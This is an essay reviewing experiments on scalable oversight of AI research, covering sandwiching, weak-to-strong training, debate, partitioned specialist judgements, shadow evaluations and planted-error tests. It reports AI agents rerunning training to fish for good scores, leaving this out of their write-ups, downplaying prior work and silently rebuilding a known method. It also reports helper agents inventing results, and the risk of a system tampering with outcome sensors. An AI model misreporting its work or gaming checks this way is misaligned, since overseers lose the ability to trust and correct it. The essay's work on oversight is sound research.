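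Researchers can run the protocol on an open-ended task. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the users could neither fully state what they wanted nor reliably check what they got, much like someone commissioning research. But the researchers still fixed a checklist of requirements in advance, drawn from ordinary websites that many people know how to build.

### Practice and proof

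These objections apply to using sandwiching experiments as grounds for trusting a method when nobody can check the result. The experiments can also serve as practice, in which researchers learn how to run human oversight, build tools for it and find out how it tends to fail. They keep what they have learned even if the method turns out not to work on superhuman research.

Cotra thought the success of alignment might depend on many small details, such as which judges to hire, how to train them, exactly what to ask them and how to combine their answers. She estimated that between a third and three-quarters of the value of this research came from discovering or verifying a long-term solution. She attributed the rest to this kind of know-how and to having more helpful AI systems in the years before superintelligence.

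Through practice in the 2022 trial, participants learned to ask the assistant about each answer option separately, resetting it in between, to expose inconsistencies. The researchers learned that people who share an assistant can be overconfident as a group. Both lessons would help a team supervising automated research, but neither shows that the team would succeed.

Failures also carry over more easily than successes. If overseers confidently accept wrong answers on a law exam, a laboratory has good reason not to trust the same method with research that is harder to judge. Methods that rely on help from a model are an exception, because the model may have been too weak to help. Cotra expected that some methods might have to wait for better models, and in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges who clearly benefited from debate were in the most capable pairings. A failure in 2022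 may therefore be weak evidence against the same method in 2026.

Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was less convinced by the case for practice. He thought companies would probably develop the know-how and the more helpful systems anyway, and that researchers who tried to make a useful product would spend much of their time on engineering with little relevance to alignment. Cotra agreed that much of this development would happen by default, but guessed that it would happen a couple of years later without a deliberate effort, which is a long delay for someone who expects superhuman research soon.

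Practice could do harm if people mistook success at it for proof that the whole alignment problem was solved. Yudkowsky imagined journalists announcing this and researchers believing them. A company under pressure to release a model might make the same mistake with a good sandwiching result.

### Four conditions for transfer

The objections suggest what an experiment would need before its success could count as evidence about supervision without an answer key. These *transfer conditions* are:

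- The answer key is independent of the overseer and the model.
- The overseer lacks skill, and not just information.
- The product is open-ended.
- The errors resemble those that superhuman research would contain.

Even an experiment that met all of these conditions would not show how quickly reliability falls as the gap widens. But each missing condition is a specific reason the method might succeed in the experiment and fail afterwards.

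Independence matters because only the answer key can distinguish a correct answer from one that people merely agree on. If the people who wrote the key share the overseers' misconceptions, their shared mistakes count as successes. The same is true if the key comes from the model under test or a closely related model. Researchers can also make an independent key less independent by revising their method against it until the method passes. The website experiment was open-ended, but language models wrote the requirements and another model did the grading, so it gave up some independence for realism.

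The two tasks in the 2022 trial show the difference between lacking information and lacking skill. Any fluent, college-educated reader should be able to answer the questions about the stories given enough time, which was all the participants lacked. They asked the assistant for a quotation, searched for it in the text and checked it themselves. Many of the exam questions required specialist knowledge, and there was no text to search. With the assistant's help, the accuracy of the group's vote rose by 36 points on the stories and by 12 on the exams. The tasks differed in other ways too, but debate shows a similar pattern, with less benefit once the judge can read the passage. Overseers of superhuman research might have all the code and results and still not understand them.

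An experiment needs an open-ended product because choosing the question, noticing what is missing and deciding what a result means are large parts of judging research. A method that works only when someone has already listed the possible answers has not been tested on any of these.

The condition about errors is probably the hardest to meet. The assistant in the 2022 trial made errors typical of a model that was poor at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. In superhuman research, training would have removed the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving only those they miss. These might come from a system much better than its reviewers at predicting what they will believe. Researchers who insert errors by hand are limited to the kinds that people can think of.

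This condition also makes an independent answer key harder to build. If no expert would notice an error, no expert can add it to the key by inspecting the work. To test overseers on such errors, researchers have to know about them in some other way, for instance because they planted them or because later events revealed them.

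## Stand-ins for the missing experts

Researchers can keep experts in their experiments by choosing an overseer and a model that are both less able than people who know the answers. They can also try to make the experts more able than the model by giving them AI assistance or by dividing a hard judgement among several experts.

### Small models in place of people

In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiment, Burns and colleagues studied a version of the problem using tasks that people could already grade. All their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

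The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, models answered questions with two possible answers from 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the second, they found the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of several ChatGPT answers a human rater would prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
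|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

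The confidence reward, which encourages the student to keep its answer even when the weak label differs, had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help on every benchmark, and no method worked on all three kinds of task.

The worst results came from reward modelling, which is the closest of the three to how developers actually align models. Its "true labels" are also the least independent of human judgment. They are human preferences, which become unreliable when a model outperforms its raters, whereas a chess puzzle has a best move regardless of what anyone thinks.

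Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment is probably easier than the real problem. They called the first imitation saliency. A future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will be good at predicting what people think, so if people train it on their own judgements, it might learn to say what they would say. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating their supervisors, which were small language models, and larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisor's mistakes.

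The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students had probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so the weak labels only had to bring out what they had already learned. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out because no person has written it down. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, which suggests leakage isn't the whole explanation.

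Later work supports the idea that a student can outperform its supervisor mainly because of the student's earlier training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of two families of open language models, saved at successive points in training. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in training. In the simplified case that the researchers could analyse mathematically, the student has to start reasonably close to the right concept, and it improves only until it reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Nobody knows whether a model's training text brings it close to a good concept of, say, which experiments are evidence that another model is safe.

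### What the score needs

Burns and colleagues used true labels both to compute the final score and to check their methods many times while improving them. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of these earlier checks.

For research beyond human skill, a laboratory could not calculate the performance gap recovered, because it would have no true labels for training the second copy of the large model. Deciding when to stop training would also be a problem. Students often improved at first and then started to pick up the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers called this cheating because they needed the true labels to find that moment.

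The laboratory could still measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, but that rate alone doesn't show how accurate the student is. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 two-way questions and the student gives a different answer on 25 of them. The student gets 85 right if the supervisor was wrong on all 25, but only 35 if the supervisor was right on all 25. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to filter out the unreliable weak labels, with a result that its title calls "near-lossless". The filter is a small network that learns from examples with true labels, so the method reduces the need for expert answers but doesn't remove it.

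The weak-to-strong experiment does well on the transfer condition of skill, since the small model sees the same question as the large one and still gets it wrong. It does badly on open-endedness because every task has a short answer. Its errors are those of a small language model, and it is unclear how closely they resemble those of an alignment researcher. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

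Carro and colleagues later showed the same kind of debate to people and to weaker models. People who began with a false belief about the general topic raised their accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, although with only 45 people this change was not statistically significant on its own. To create a comparable group, the researchers instructed models to hold the false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Models without this instruction were also poor substitutes for people, because they answered about 80% of the questions correctly before reading anything, compared with about 48% for people.

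A laboratory that tests an oversight method only on weak models could draw the wrong conclusion about people, and the error might vary with the model it chose. Such tests are more useful for ruling out bad methods with little effort than for approving good ones.

### Missing information and missing skill

In 2022, Samuel Bowman proposed *artificial sandwiching*, a sandwiching experiment in which a deliberately limited language model replaces the non-expert. For him, the main attraction was speed. An experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. With models, researchers can try a new idea in a few hours.

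In one of Bowman's examples, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones about exam questions. In another, a model that can only read short texts must answer a question about a long document by questioning a model that can read long texts.

One difficulty he saw is that two models of the same type may have the same goals. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one should just hand over the task and accept the answer, and researchers would learn nothing about oversight. Researchers may have to add a conflict, for instance by telling one debater to defend the wrong answer.

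A reader proposed doing this with chess. A weak player would get advice from a strong program that occasionally recommended a move that looked harmless to the player but that an expert would recognise as disastrous. This would come closer than most designs to meeting the condition about errors, because the overseer would tend to miss the mistakes, but it would still have a single correct outcome. Another reader objected that such experiments leave out what makes sandwiching interesting, which is conveying the overseer's wishes to the more capable model. An overseer who only has to choose between two answers has hardly any wishes to convey.

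Bowman's long-document example limits the overseer in a different way from the exam debate, because the weaker model might understand the document well if it could read it all. Many debate experiments create the same limit by hiding a text from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this with other kinds of limit on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked their quotations against it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, no text was hidden from the judge, which was usually limited only by being a weaker model.

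Debate clearly helped only when the article was hidden, and even then judges did no better than those who simply got to read it.

The hidden article mattered because debaters could fill gaps in the judge's knowledge by quoting from it. Suppose the question is why a character in a story left town. One debater quotes a sentence in which she admits she is afraid of her brother, and the tool confirms that the sentence is in the story. The judge now knows what the debater knows on this point and can understand it equally well. If the quotation is misleading, the other debater can quote the next sentence.

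Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an experiment shows that a model is safe. The reviewer has the code, the transcripts and the results, and every quotation from them is genuine. The experiment provides no evidence of safety because its scenario would never tempt a misaligned model, but the reviewer doesn't realise this. No withheld text would settle the matter. Another AI system could explain the problem, but the reviewer would then have to judge the explanation, which takes some of the skill needed to spot the problem in the first place.

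Experimenters often hide a text from the judge, partly because this limit is easy to remove. Once they show the judge the article, the same judge can serve as the expert. They have no comparable way to quickly turn a weak judge of research into a strong one. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, so experiments should include gaps of those kinds as well.

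Supervising automated research is sometimes a problem of missing information. A competent reviewer with ten thousand pages of logs may only need someone to point to the right page, and experiments with hidden texts are reasonable evidence about such cases. They are much weaker evidence about work that the reviewer could read in full and still misjudge.

### Giving experts the same help

Cotra's 2021 proposal includes a method for models that outperform the best people. Her example is a model that picks stocks better than any hedge-fund analyst. A group of top analysts and a group of ordinary people would each train a copy of the model with their feedback, both using the best AI assistance available. If the assistance is good enough, expertise should no longer affect how well people supervise, so the two copies should behave similarly.

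This proposal has an advantage over small models and hidden texts, because researchers could use it on actual superhuman work. The task could be as open-ended as they liked, the overseers would lack skill in the ordinary sense, and the errors would be those a superhuman model makes. But the proposal lacks an independent answer key, because the analysts meant to provide one use the same assistant as everyone else.

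Suppose analysts correctly predict whether a stock will rise or fall 70% of the time, ordinary people 50% of the time, and the assistant 80% of the time. Without the assistant's help, the two groups would agree on about half of the stocks if their mistakes were independent. If everyone simply follows the assistant, both groups are right 80% of the time. They also agree on every stock, including the 20% they get wrong, so the experiment would give a perfect result even though nobody had supervised anything.

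Something like this happened on a small scale in the 2022 trial, where people who had consulted the same assistant were far too confident as a group. A persuasive assistant can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the single adviser raised average confidence from 57% to 73% but did not raise accuracy. Expertise is only a partial defence, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

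A disagreement between the two groups would be more informative than agreement. It would show that expertise still makes a difference with the assistance, so ordinary people cannot yet replace experts, and the best experts may not be good enough either. The comparison can therefore only show that a method has failed. Giving the groups different assistants would help to the extent that the assistants make different mistakes. Researchers could also have the analysts write down their own view before they see any advice, which would at least show how often the assistant changed an expert's mind, though not whether the new view was better.

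### Specialists who can only rule answers out

When no single expert can judge an answer, several experts may each be able to judge part of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't say what disease a patient has but can rule out heart disease. They show how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such judgements, without knowing the right answers.

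Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A yes gives them an ordinary correct answer, and a no rules out that option. Because they chose the specialist at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.

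Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the model's unknown accuracy, and *r* the share of these questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it can't have picked the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *A*, it has picked one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

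and so

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. Yin and colleagues' equivalent formula uses how often the model avoids the ruled-out option, which is 95% here, and gives 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

A ruled-out option contains less information than a correct answer, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* ruled-out options to match the precision of one correct answer. Here *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the model's accuracy. The result is about 3.4 in the example, but 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

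Yin and colleagues tested the method with two small OpenAI models on questions with known answers. The middle column below uses only ruled-out options, enough of them to match the precision of a sample of ordinary answers. The last column combines that sample with ruled-out options.

| Estimated accuracy | Full answer key | Ruled-out options only | Both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
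| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates are close to the truth except on GPQA, which has few questions. The method did worse when the task was to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On a small set of reports, the model's estimated accuracy was about 19% using ordinary answers and 11% using ruled-out options, with a standard deviation of around 16 points.

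The researchers also used the estimate to improve AI systems. They had a program search for better ways to combine several calls to a model, and scored each candidate by how well it avoided the ruled-out options. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones at answering science questions, doing mathematics and classifying medical abstracts. This is encouraging because a laboratory could use such a score to guide development as well as measure it.

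However, no specialists took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so they tested the statistical method but not how accurately doctors rule out options. Real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer. If they did so 2% of the time in the 85% example, the estimate would fall to about 80%.

A more dangerous error arises if specialists rule out only the options that are easy to reject. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on four-option questions and should therefore pick the ruled-out option 10% of the time. If the specialists reject only absurd options that the model never chooses, its estimated accuracy is 100%. Random assignment prevents this as long as every specialist gives a definite answer. But specialists will probably say "I don't know" most often about the plausible wrong options, and leaving those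 questions out would make the model look better than it is.

### Ruling things out in a research report

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a research report has no fixed set of options to rule out. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a ruled-out option may be hard to define for open-ended work, and that the method fails if the right answer is ambiguous. They suggest that some open-ended problems can be restructured so that experts can rule options out. For example, when a large service breaks down, the engineers responsible for each component can report that the fault isn't in theirs.

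Something similar might work for parts of alignment research. Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method made a model more honest. A statistician could rule out chance as the explanation for the higher honesty score, an engineer could rule out that the test questions were in the training data, and someone who studies test awareness might be able to rule out that the model recognised the test. Each would need to understand only one part of the project.

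But unlike the options in an exam, two of these explanations could be true at once, or the real one could be missing from the list. Eliminating three bad explanations makes the report's conclusion more credible, but how much more depends on how many others are left. Some flaws also fall outside every specialist's area. If ten studies share a false assumption about how models behave, ten reviewers who each check one study may all judge their study sound.

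A specialist could instead reject the whole report because of a flaw in their own field, which would give a laboratory a minimum number of flawed reports. If specialists examine 100 reports and correctly reject 12, at least 12 were flawed. In the exam, researchers can estimate the total number of errors from the ones they catch, because with four options they know they catch one wrong answer in three. For research reports, nobody knows what share of the flawed reports the specialists catch. If they catch half, about 24 of the 100 reports are flawed, and if they catch one in five, about 60 are. To measure that share, a laboratory would need some reports whose flaws it already knew.

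## Research problems whose answers are already known

A laboratory can't tell what share of flawed reports its specialists catch unless it already knows which reports are flawed. To get a rough answer key for open-ended work, it could give an AI system a research problem that people have recently solved and compare the system's work with theirs. It could also put mistakes into a report on purpose and see whether reviewers notice them.

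### Finished research that the model hasn't read

Bowkis and colleagues propose taking fuzzy tasks with known solutions from finished research that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model usually knows nothing about this research. Researchers on each project had to decide which hypothesis to pursue and what an ambiguous result meant, and it may since have become clear whether they were right.

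In the proposal closest to sandwiching, non-experts try to solve one of these problems with help from AI agents. Researchers vary how the team works and how it reviews the agents' output, then measure how well each arrangement reproduces the correct result. In another proposal, an agent receives the records of a finished project, including meeting notes, intermediate documents and code, and has to continue the work, and researchers compare its progress with what people achieved. Such records contain dead ends and changes of mind that published papers leave out, so researchers could use them to test agents on the decisions people make midway through a project.

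The closest experiment so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. In their design, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have shifted away from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance for experiments. It handled nearly all the engineering alone, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

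The agents showed poor judgement. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A repeat of the project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

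Nguyen and the other graders were good judges mainly because they had spent months on the same questions. This head start doesn't depend on greater skill, so it could last for a while after AI systems become the better researchers. Someone who has already worked through a problem can often spot a mistake made by a cleverer newcomer. But the advantage shrinks if a system can learn more about the question in six days than its graders did in months.

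A head start can also bias graders. These graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider these papers unambiguously poor. The bias would matter more for a good paper that took a different approach.

### An answer key with a number

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that relied less on graders' opinions. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The human-written paper on SDPO was too recent for the agents to have read. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

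On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but the model's method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents' write-ups made their results look better than they were. When the agents were struggling, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also played down existing work they had used. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

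The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better in this respect. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and if anything the agents gave up marketable claims too readily. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. Two studies are too few to show which behaviour is typical, and the tasks differed. Epoch's agents were trying to get a high score, while those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer.

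The misleading write-ups may be more useful for oversight research than the scores. They are open-ended reports by capable models, with faults that nobody asked the models to include, and Epoch measured how large the real gains were. A laboratory could give reports like these to people with different kinds of assistance and see who notices the faults. Neither study did this, and neither required anyone less skilled than the agents to supervise them, so both measured how well agents do research but not how well people can oversee it.

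### Predicting how experiments turn out

Rediscovering a whole paper takes a lot of resources, and Kirgis and colleagues could manage only two. Asking for a prediction of an experiment's outcome is a less demanding test. Anyone who directs research has to guess which experiments are worth running, and the actual outcome provides the answer, so no expert has to write one.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked GPT-4.1 which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The model initially did no better than guessing. After it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a program to look up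 older papers, it was right 77% of the time.

The researchers also gave 45 pairs to 25 specialists, with five people judging each pair. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the pairs and the trained system on 29. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the specialists could tell which idea would win. Each specialist sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time, so the agreement is little evidence of a shared understanding of the field.

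Published papers tend to report that the new method did better, so a model might score well just by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy didn't depend much on which idea was newer. Their system still chose correctly 63.6% of the time on ideas from unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to compare ideas can match or beat frontier models. That result covers only language benchmarks and relies on leaderboard records that may contain errors.

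Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran new experiments instead of using published results. They had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half intended to raise the program's score and half to lower it. Five frontier models then predicted the new score from the old one, the idea and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

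The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on a task with tables of numbers and 0.02 on a leaf-classification task. A laboratory that had tested it only on the first task would have badly overestimated its reliability on the second, although both are ordinary machine-learning competitions with clear scores. Predicting a benchmark score and judging a safety argument presumably differ much more than these two tasks do.

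Bowkis and colleagues consider whether predictions could still help with alignment. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would also get better at designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, since both tasks require some understanding of why models behave as they do. But the agent learns only to predict the results of the existing tests, so if those tests measure honesty poorly, it can predict them perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model is honest.

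Researchers can check such hopes against finished research before relying on them. They could train a model on several of these easier tasks and see which ones improve its performance on research problems that people solved after its training cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has appeared since then.

### Judging by hindsight

Cotra's stock-picking example uses known outcomes in another way, to test the analysts' supervision. Researchers could train one copy of a model on feedback from analysts who have the best available AI assistance, and another using hindsight about which shares rose over a year. If the first copy does about as well as the second, the analysts' supervision has probably brought out most of what the model can do. If it does much worse, the supervision is missing something, even if the analysts were happy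 with it.

People can judge a model's share picks by how the shares later perform, because a good outcome is often easier to recognise than a good decision, especially after some time has passed. They don't have to be better than the model at choosing shares, and the result doesn't depend on analysts' opinions, so this is one of the few checks that could still work after the model has surpassed every expert.

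Cotra proposed it only as a check during research. She found it scary to rely entirely on medium- and long-run outcomes to train superhuman models, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to see what happened. People would then reward the system for outcomes that only looked good. She thought that relying on outcomes before systems became that capable would put off the hard problem, when researchers should be practising the kind of supervision they will eventually need.

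Hindsight also works better for some alignment questions than for others. A year from now, researchers may know whether other teams could repeat a result or whether a training method still works on newer models, but they can't safely wait to find out whether a model would cause a disaster.

### What finished research leaves out

Published research is mostly research that worked. Suppose a laboratory tests its reviewers on 100 finished projects, of which 90 reached a sound conclusion. A reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the bad projects. The shadow evaluations had the opposite problem, because both of the agents' papers were bad. The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the authors' objections. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it recognised poor research or would have rejected anything.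 A useful test needs both good and bad work, with separate scores for each.

Problems with known answers are selected even before publication, since somebody had to solve them. An agent given such a problem can reasonably assume that a solution exists. Real researchers don't know whether their problem has one, and deciding when to give up is a large part of their work. Records of a project's failed directions could help address this, if the laboratory kept them.

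Published answers can also end up in the training data of newer models, as probably happened with the SDPO paper when new models came out while Epoch was completing its test. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the method's name, but its write-up didn't mention the method. Such a result is weak evidence of whether a model can discover something new. A low score doesn't prove that the answer was new to the model, either, since even the models that had probably trained on the paper didn't match its result. Each new model leaves fewer finished problems usable as tests. Unpublished work stays usable longer, but its authors have to be willing to share it and spend days grading.

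A good answer may also differ from the known one. Epoch largely avoided this problem because any technique that improved training as much as SDPO would have counted. A project on what honesty in a model should mean has no comparable score. If an agent proposed a better definition than the authors had, their own judgement would again be the only way to tell that it was better. The known answer helps them reject work that is clearly worse, but it doesn't help much in judging work that might be better.

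Finally, people found all these answers, so an experiment with finished research can only show how well non-experts supervise work at the level of good human scientists. Extending its results to superhuman research requires an argument, like Cotra's, that the method will keep working there.

Of the transfer conditions, finished research best meets open-endedness, because the task can be as open-ended as the original project, including the choice of what to try. Non-experts who work on it lack skill as well as information. The errors come from real models, though these models are still weaker than the researchers who grade them. Independence is good if neither the overseers nor the model has seen the result. It is weaker if the human authors shared a mistaken assumption with the rest of their field, because an agent that avoided the mistake would lose marks. This is a particular risk in alignment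 research, where few conclusions have been around long enough to be proven wrong.

### Planting errors

Software testers have long used a method called error seeding to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Someone inserts known bugs, and testers who don't know where they are search the program for bugs. The share of inserted bugs they find is an estimate of the share of real bugs they find.

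Suppose a laboratory plants 20 errors in a collection of research reports. Reviewers find 15 of them and also find 9 real errors. Then

share of planted errors found = 15/20 = 0.75

estimated number of real errors = 9/0.75 = 12

About three real errors would remain. But this assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers find real errors only 30% of the time, the estimate becomes

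9/0.30 = 30

and 21 remain. The reviewers would have handed in the same list in both cases, so the laboratory couldn't tell from the list which estimate was right.

Even if the planted errors perfectly imitate real ones, a small sample leaves the estimate uncertain. With 15 out of 20 found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which puts the number of real errors between 10 and 17. A laboratory can narrow this range by planting more errors, but that won't correct for any difference in kind between planted and real errors.

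The estimate also requires somebody to confirm that the 9 unplanted errors are real. If three were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 12 to 8. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. Nobody checked the other 440 or so comments. If all of them identified genuine errors, the estimate for the ten papers would be about 620 errors, and if only one in ten did, it would be about 62. An expert could check the comments on psychology papers. For research that no expert can evaluate, planted errors would still give a catch rate, but it would be hard to know how many real errors the model had found, and the estimate needs both numbers.

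### How hard the planted errors are

Litvak chose this method because human peer review varies too much in quality to serve as a standard, and comparing AI reviewers with each other can't reveal an error that they all miss. He drew up 62 categories of error, from faulty statistics to conclusions that don't generalise, and used them to create his 100 examples.

The first set of errors was too easy to be a useful test, and the models caught nearly all of them. After the errors were made harder over several rounds, the best system caught 71%, although neither the papers nor the models had become worse. A catch rate therefore depends as much on who writes the errors as on the reviewers, and a laboratory under pressure to show that its review process works could easily settle for easy errors.

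Litvak mentions a similar test by Chenhao Tan's research group, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors inserted into papers from eight subject areas. A different set of errors could have raised or lowered either of the two similar figures, so they shouldn't be treated as a general rate at which AI finds errors in research.

Catch rates also vary by type of error, so an overall average can mislead. Suppose reviewers find 9 of 10 planted arithmetic errors but 1 of 10 planted interpretation errors. They also find 9 real arithmetic errors and 2 real interpretation errors. Using the average catch rate of 50% gives an estimate of 11/0.5 = 22 real errors. Using separate rates gives 9/0.9 = 10 arithmetic errors and 2/0.1 = 20 interpretation errors, or 30 in total. Litvak suggests a correction along these lines to estimate which errors are common in real papers. He notes that it fails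 for error types that no system catches, because the formula would divide by zero.

*FLAWS* (2025) uses language models to insert the errors, which makes it possible to produce many more. It contains 713 examples in which an error undermines a key claim of a peer-reviewed paper, and a reviewer has to identify and locate the error. Requiring a location makes it harder to succeed with vague criticism. The inserted errors also had to fit the rest of the paper. If an error stands out, reviewers may catch it without understanding the research, and the catch rate will be too high.

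People miss planted errors too. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most of the silent defects unfixed.

### Whether they resemble a superhuman researcher's errors

Litvak calls how well planted errors match natural ones his most important unknown, and the papers he used were ordinary psychology papers written by people. The match is likely to be worse for a system that is better at research than its reviewers, if training has removed the errors they notice. Reviewers would then catch planted errors more often than real ones, and the laboratory would underestimate how many real errors remain.

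Having an agent plant the errors might help. It can plant errors that no person would think of, which comes closer to the problem of supervising superhuman research than planting them by hand. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent put errors into a body of research and another team tries to catch them with an agent's help. The teams would record which kinds of error get through, how serious they are, and which review processes work best.

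Planted errors still differ from honest mistakes, because an agent has to know the right answer to plant an error. An agent that is honestly mistaken may carry the mistake into everything else it writes on the subject. For example, an agent with a wrong theory of how models behave would use that theory to choose its experiments, interpret the results and answer objections. Changing one step of a sound paper doesn't produce connected errors like these.

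Planted errors provide an answer key that is independent of the reviewers, since the planter knows what changed, but the key covers only those changes. Because reviewers have the whole report, they can lack skill as well as information. They must notice faults without a list of options, but the task is only partly open-ended because someone else has chosen the question and done the research. Planted errors meet the condition about errors least well.

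Unlike finished research, error seeding could let a laboratory test reviewers on new work that nobody has solved independently. The person planting an error only needs to understand one step well enough to make it wrong. If reviewers caught few of the planted errors, that would be a good reason to distrust the review, since reviewers who miss errors that a person could plant will probably miss subtler ones.

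Laboratories could also collect errors discovered later, for example when a replication failed or a better model found a mistake. The physics solutions that GPT-6 Astra's answers helped to correct contained such errors. Giving the uncorrected versions to other reviewers would show how often they catch natural errors. The collection would omit errors that nobody has found yet, which may be harder to catch.

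## Replacing human judgement with a measurable score

Using finished research or planted errors still requires people to judge reports. A laboratory can avoid this by giving AI agents a research problem whose solution a program can score. The agents try ideas until the score goes up, and nobody has to judge their reasoning, because a bad idea should score low. Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind in 2026.

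### Nine agents and one number

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues chose the problem of how to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, which Burns and colleagues had posed in 2023. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and the agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered".

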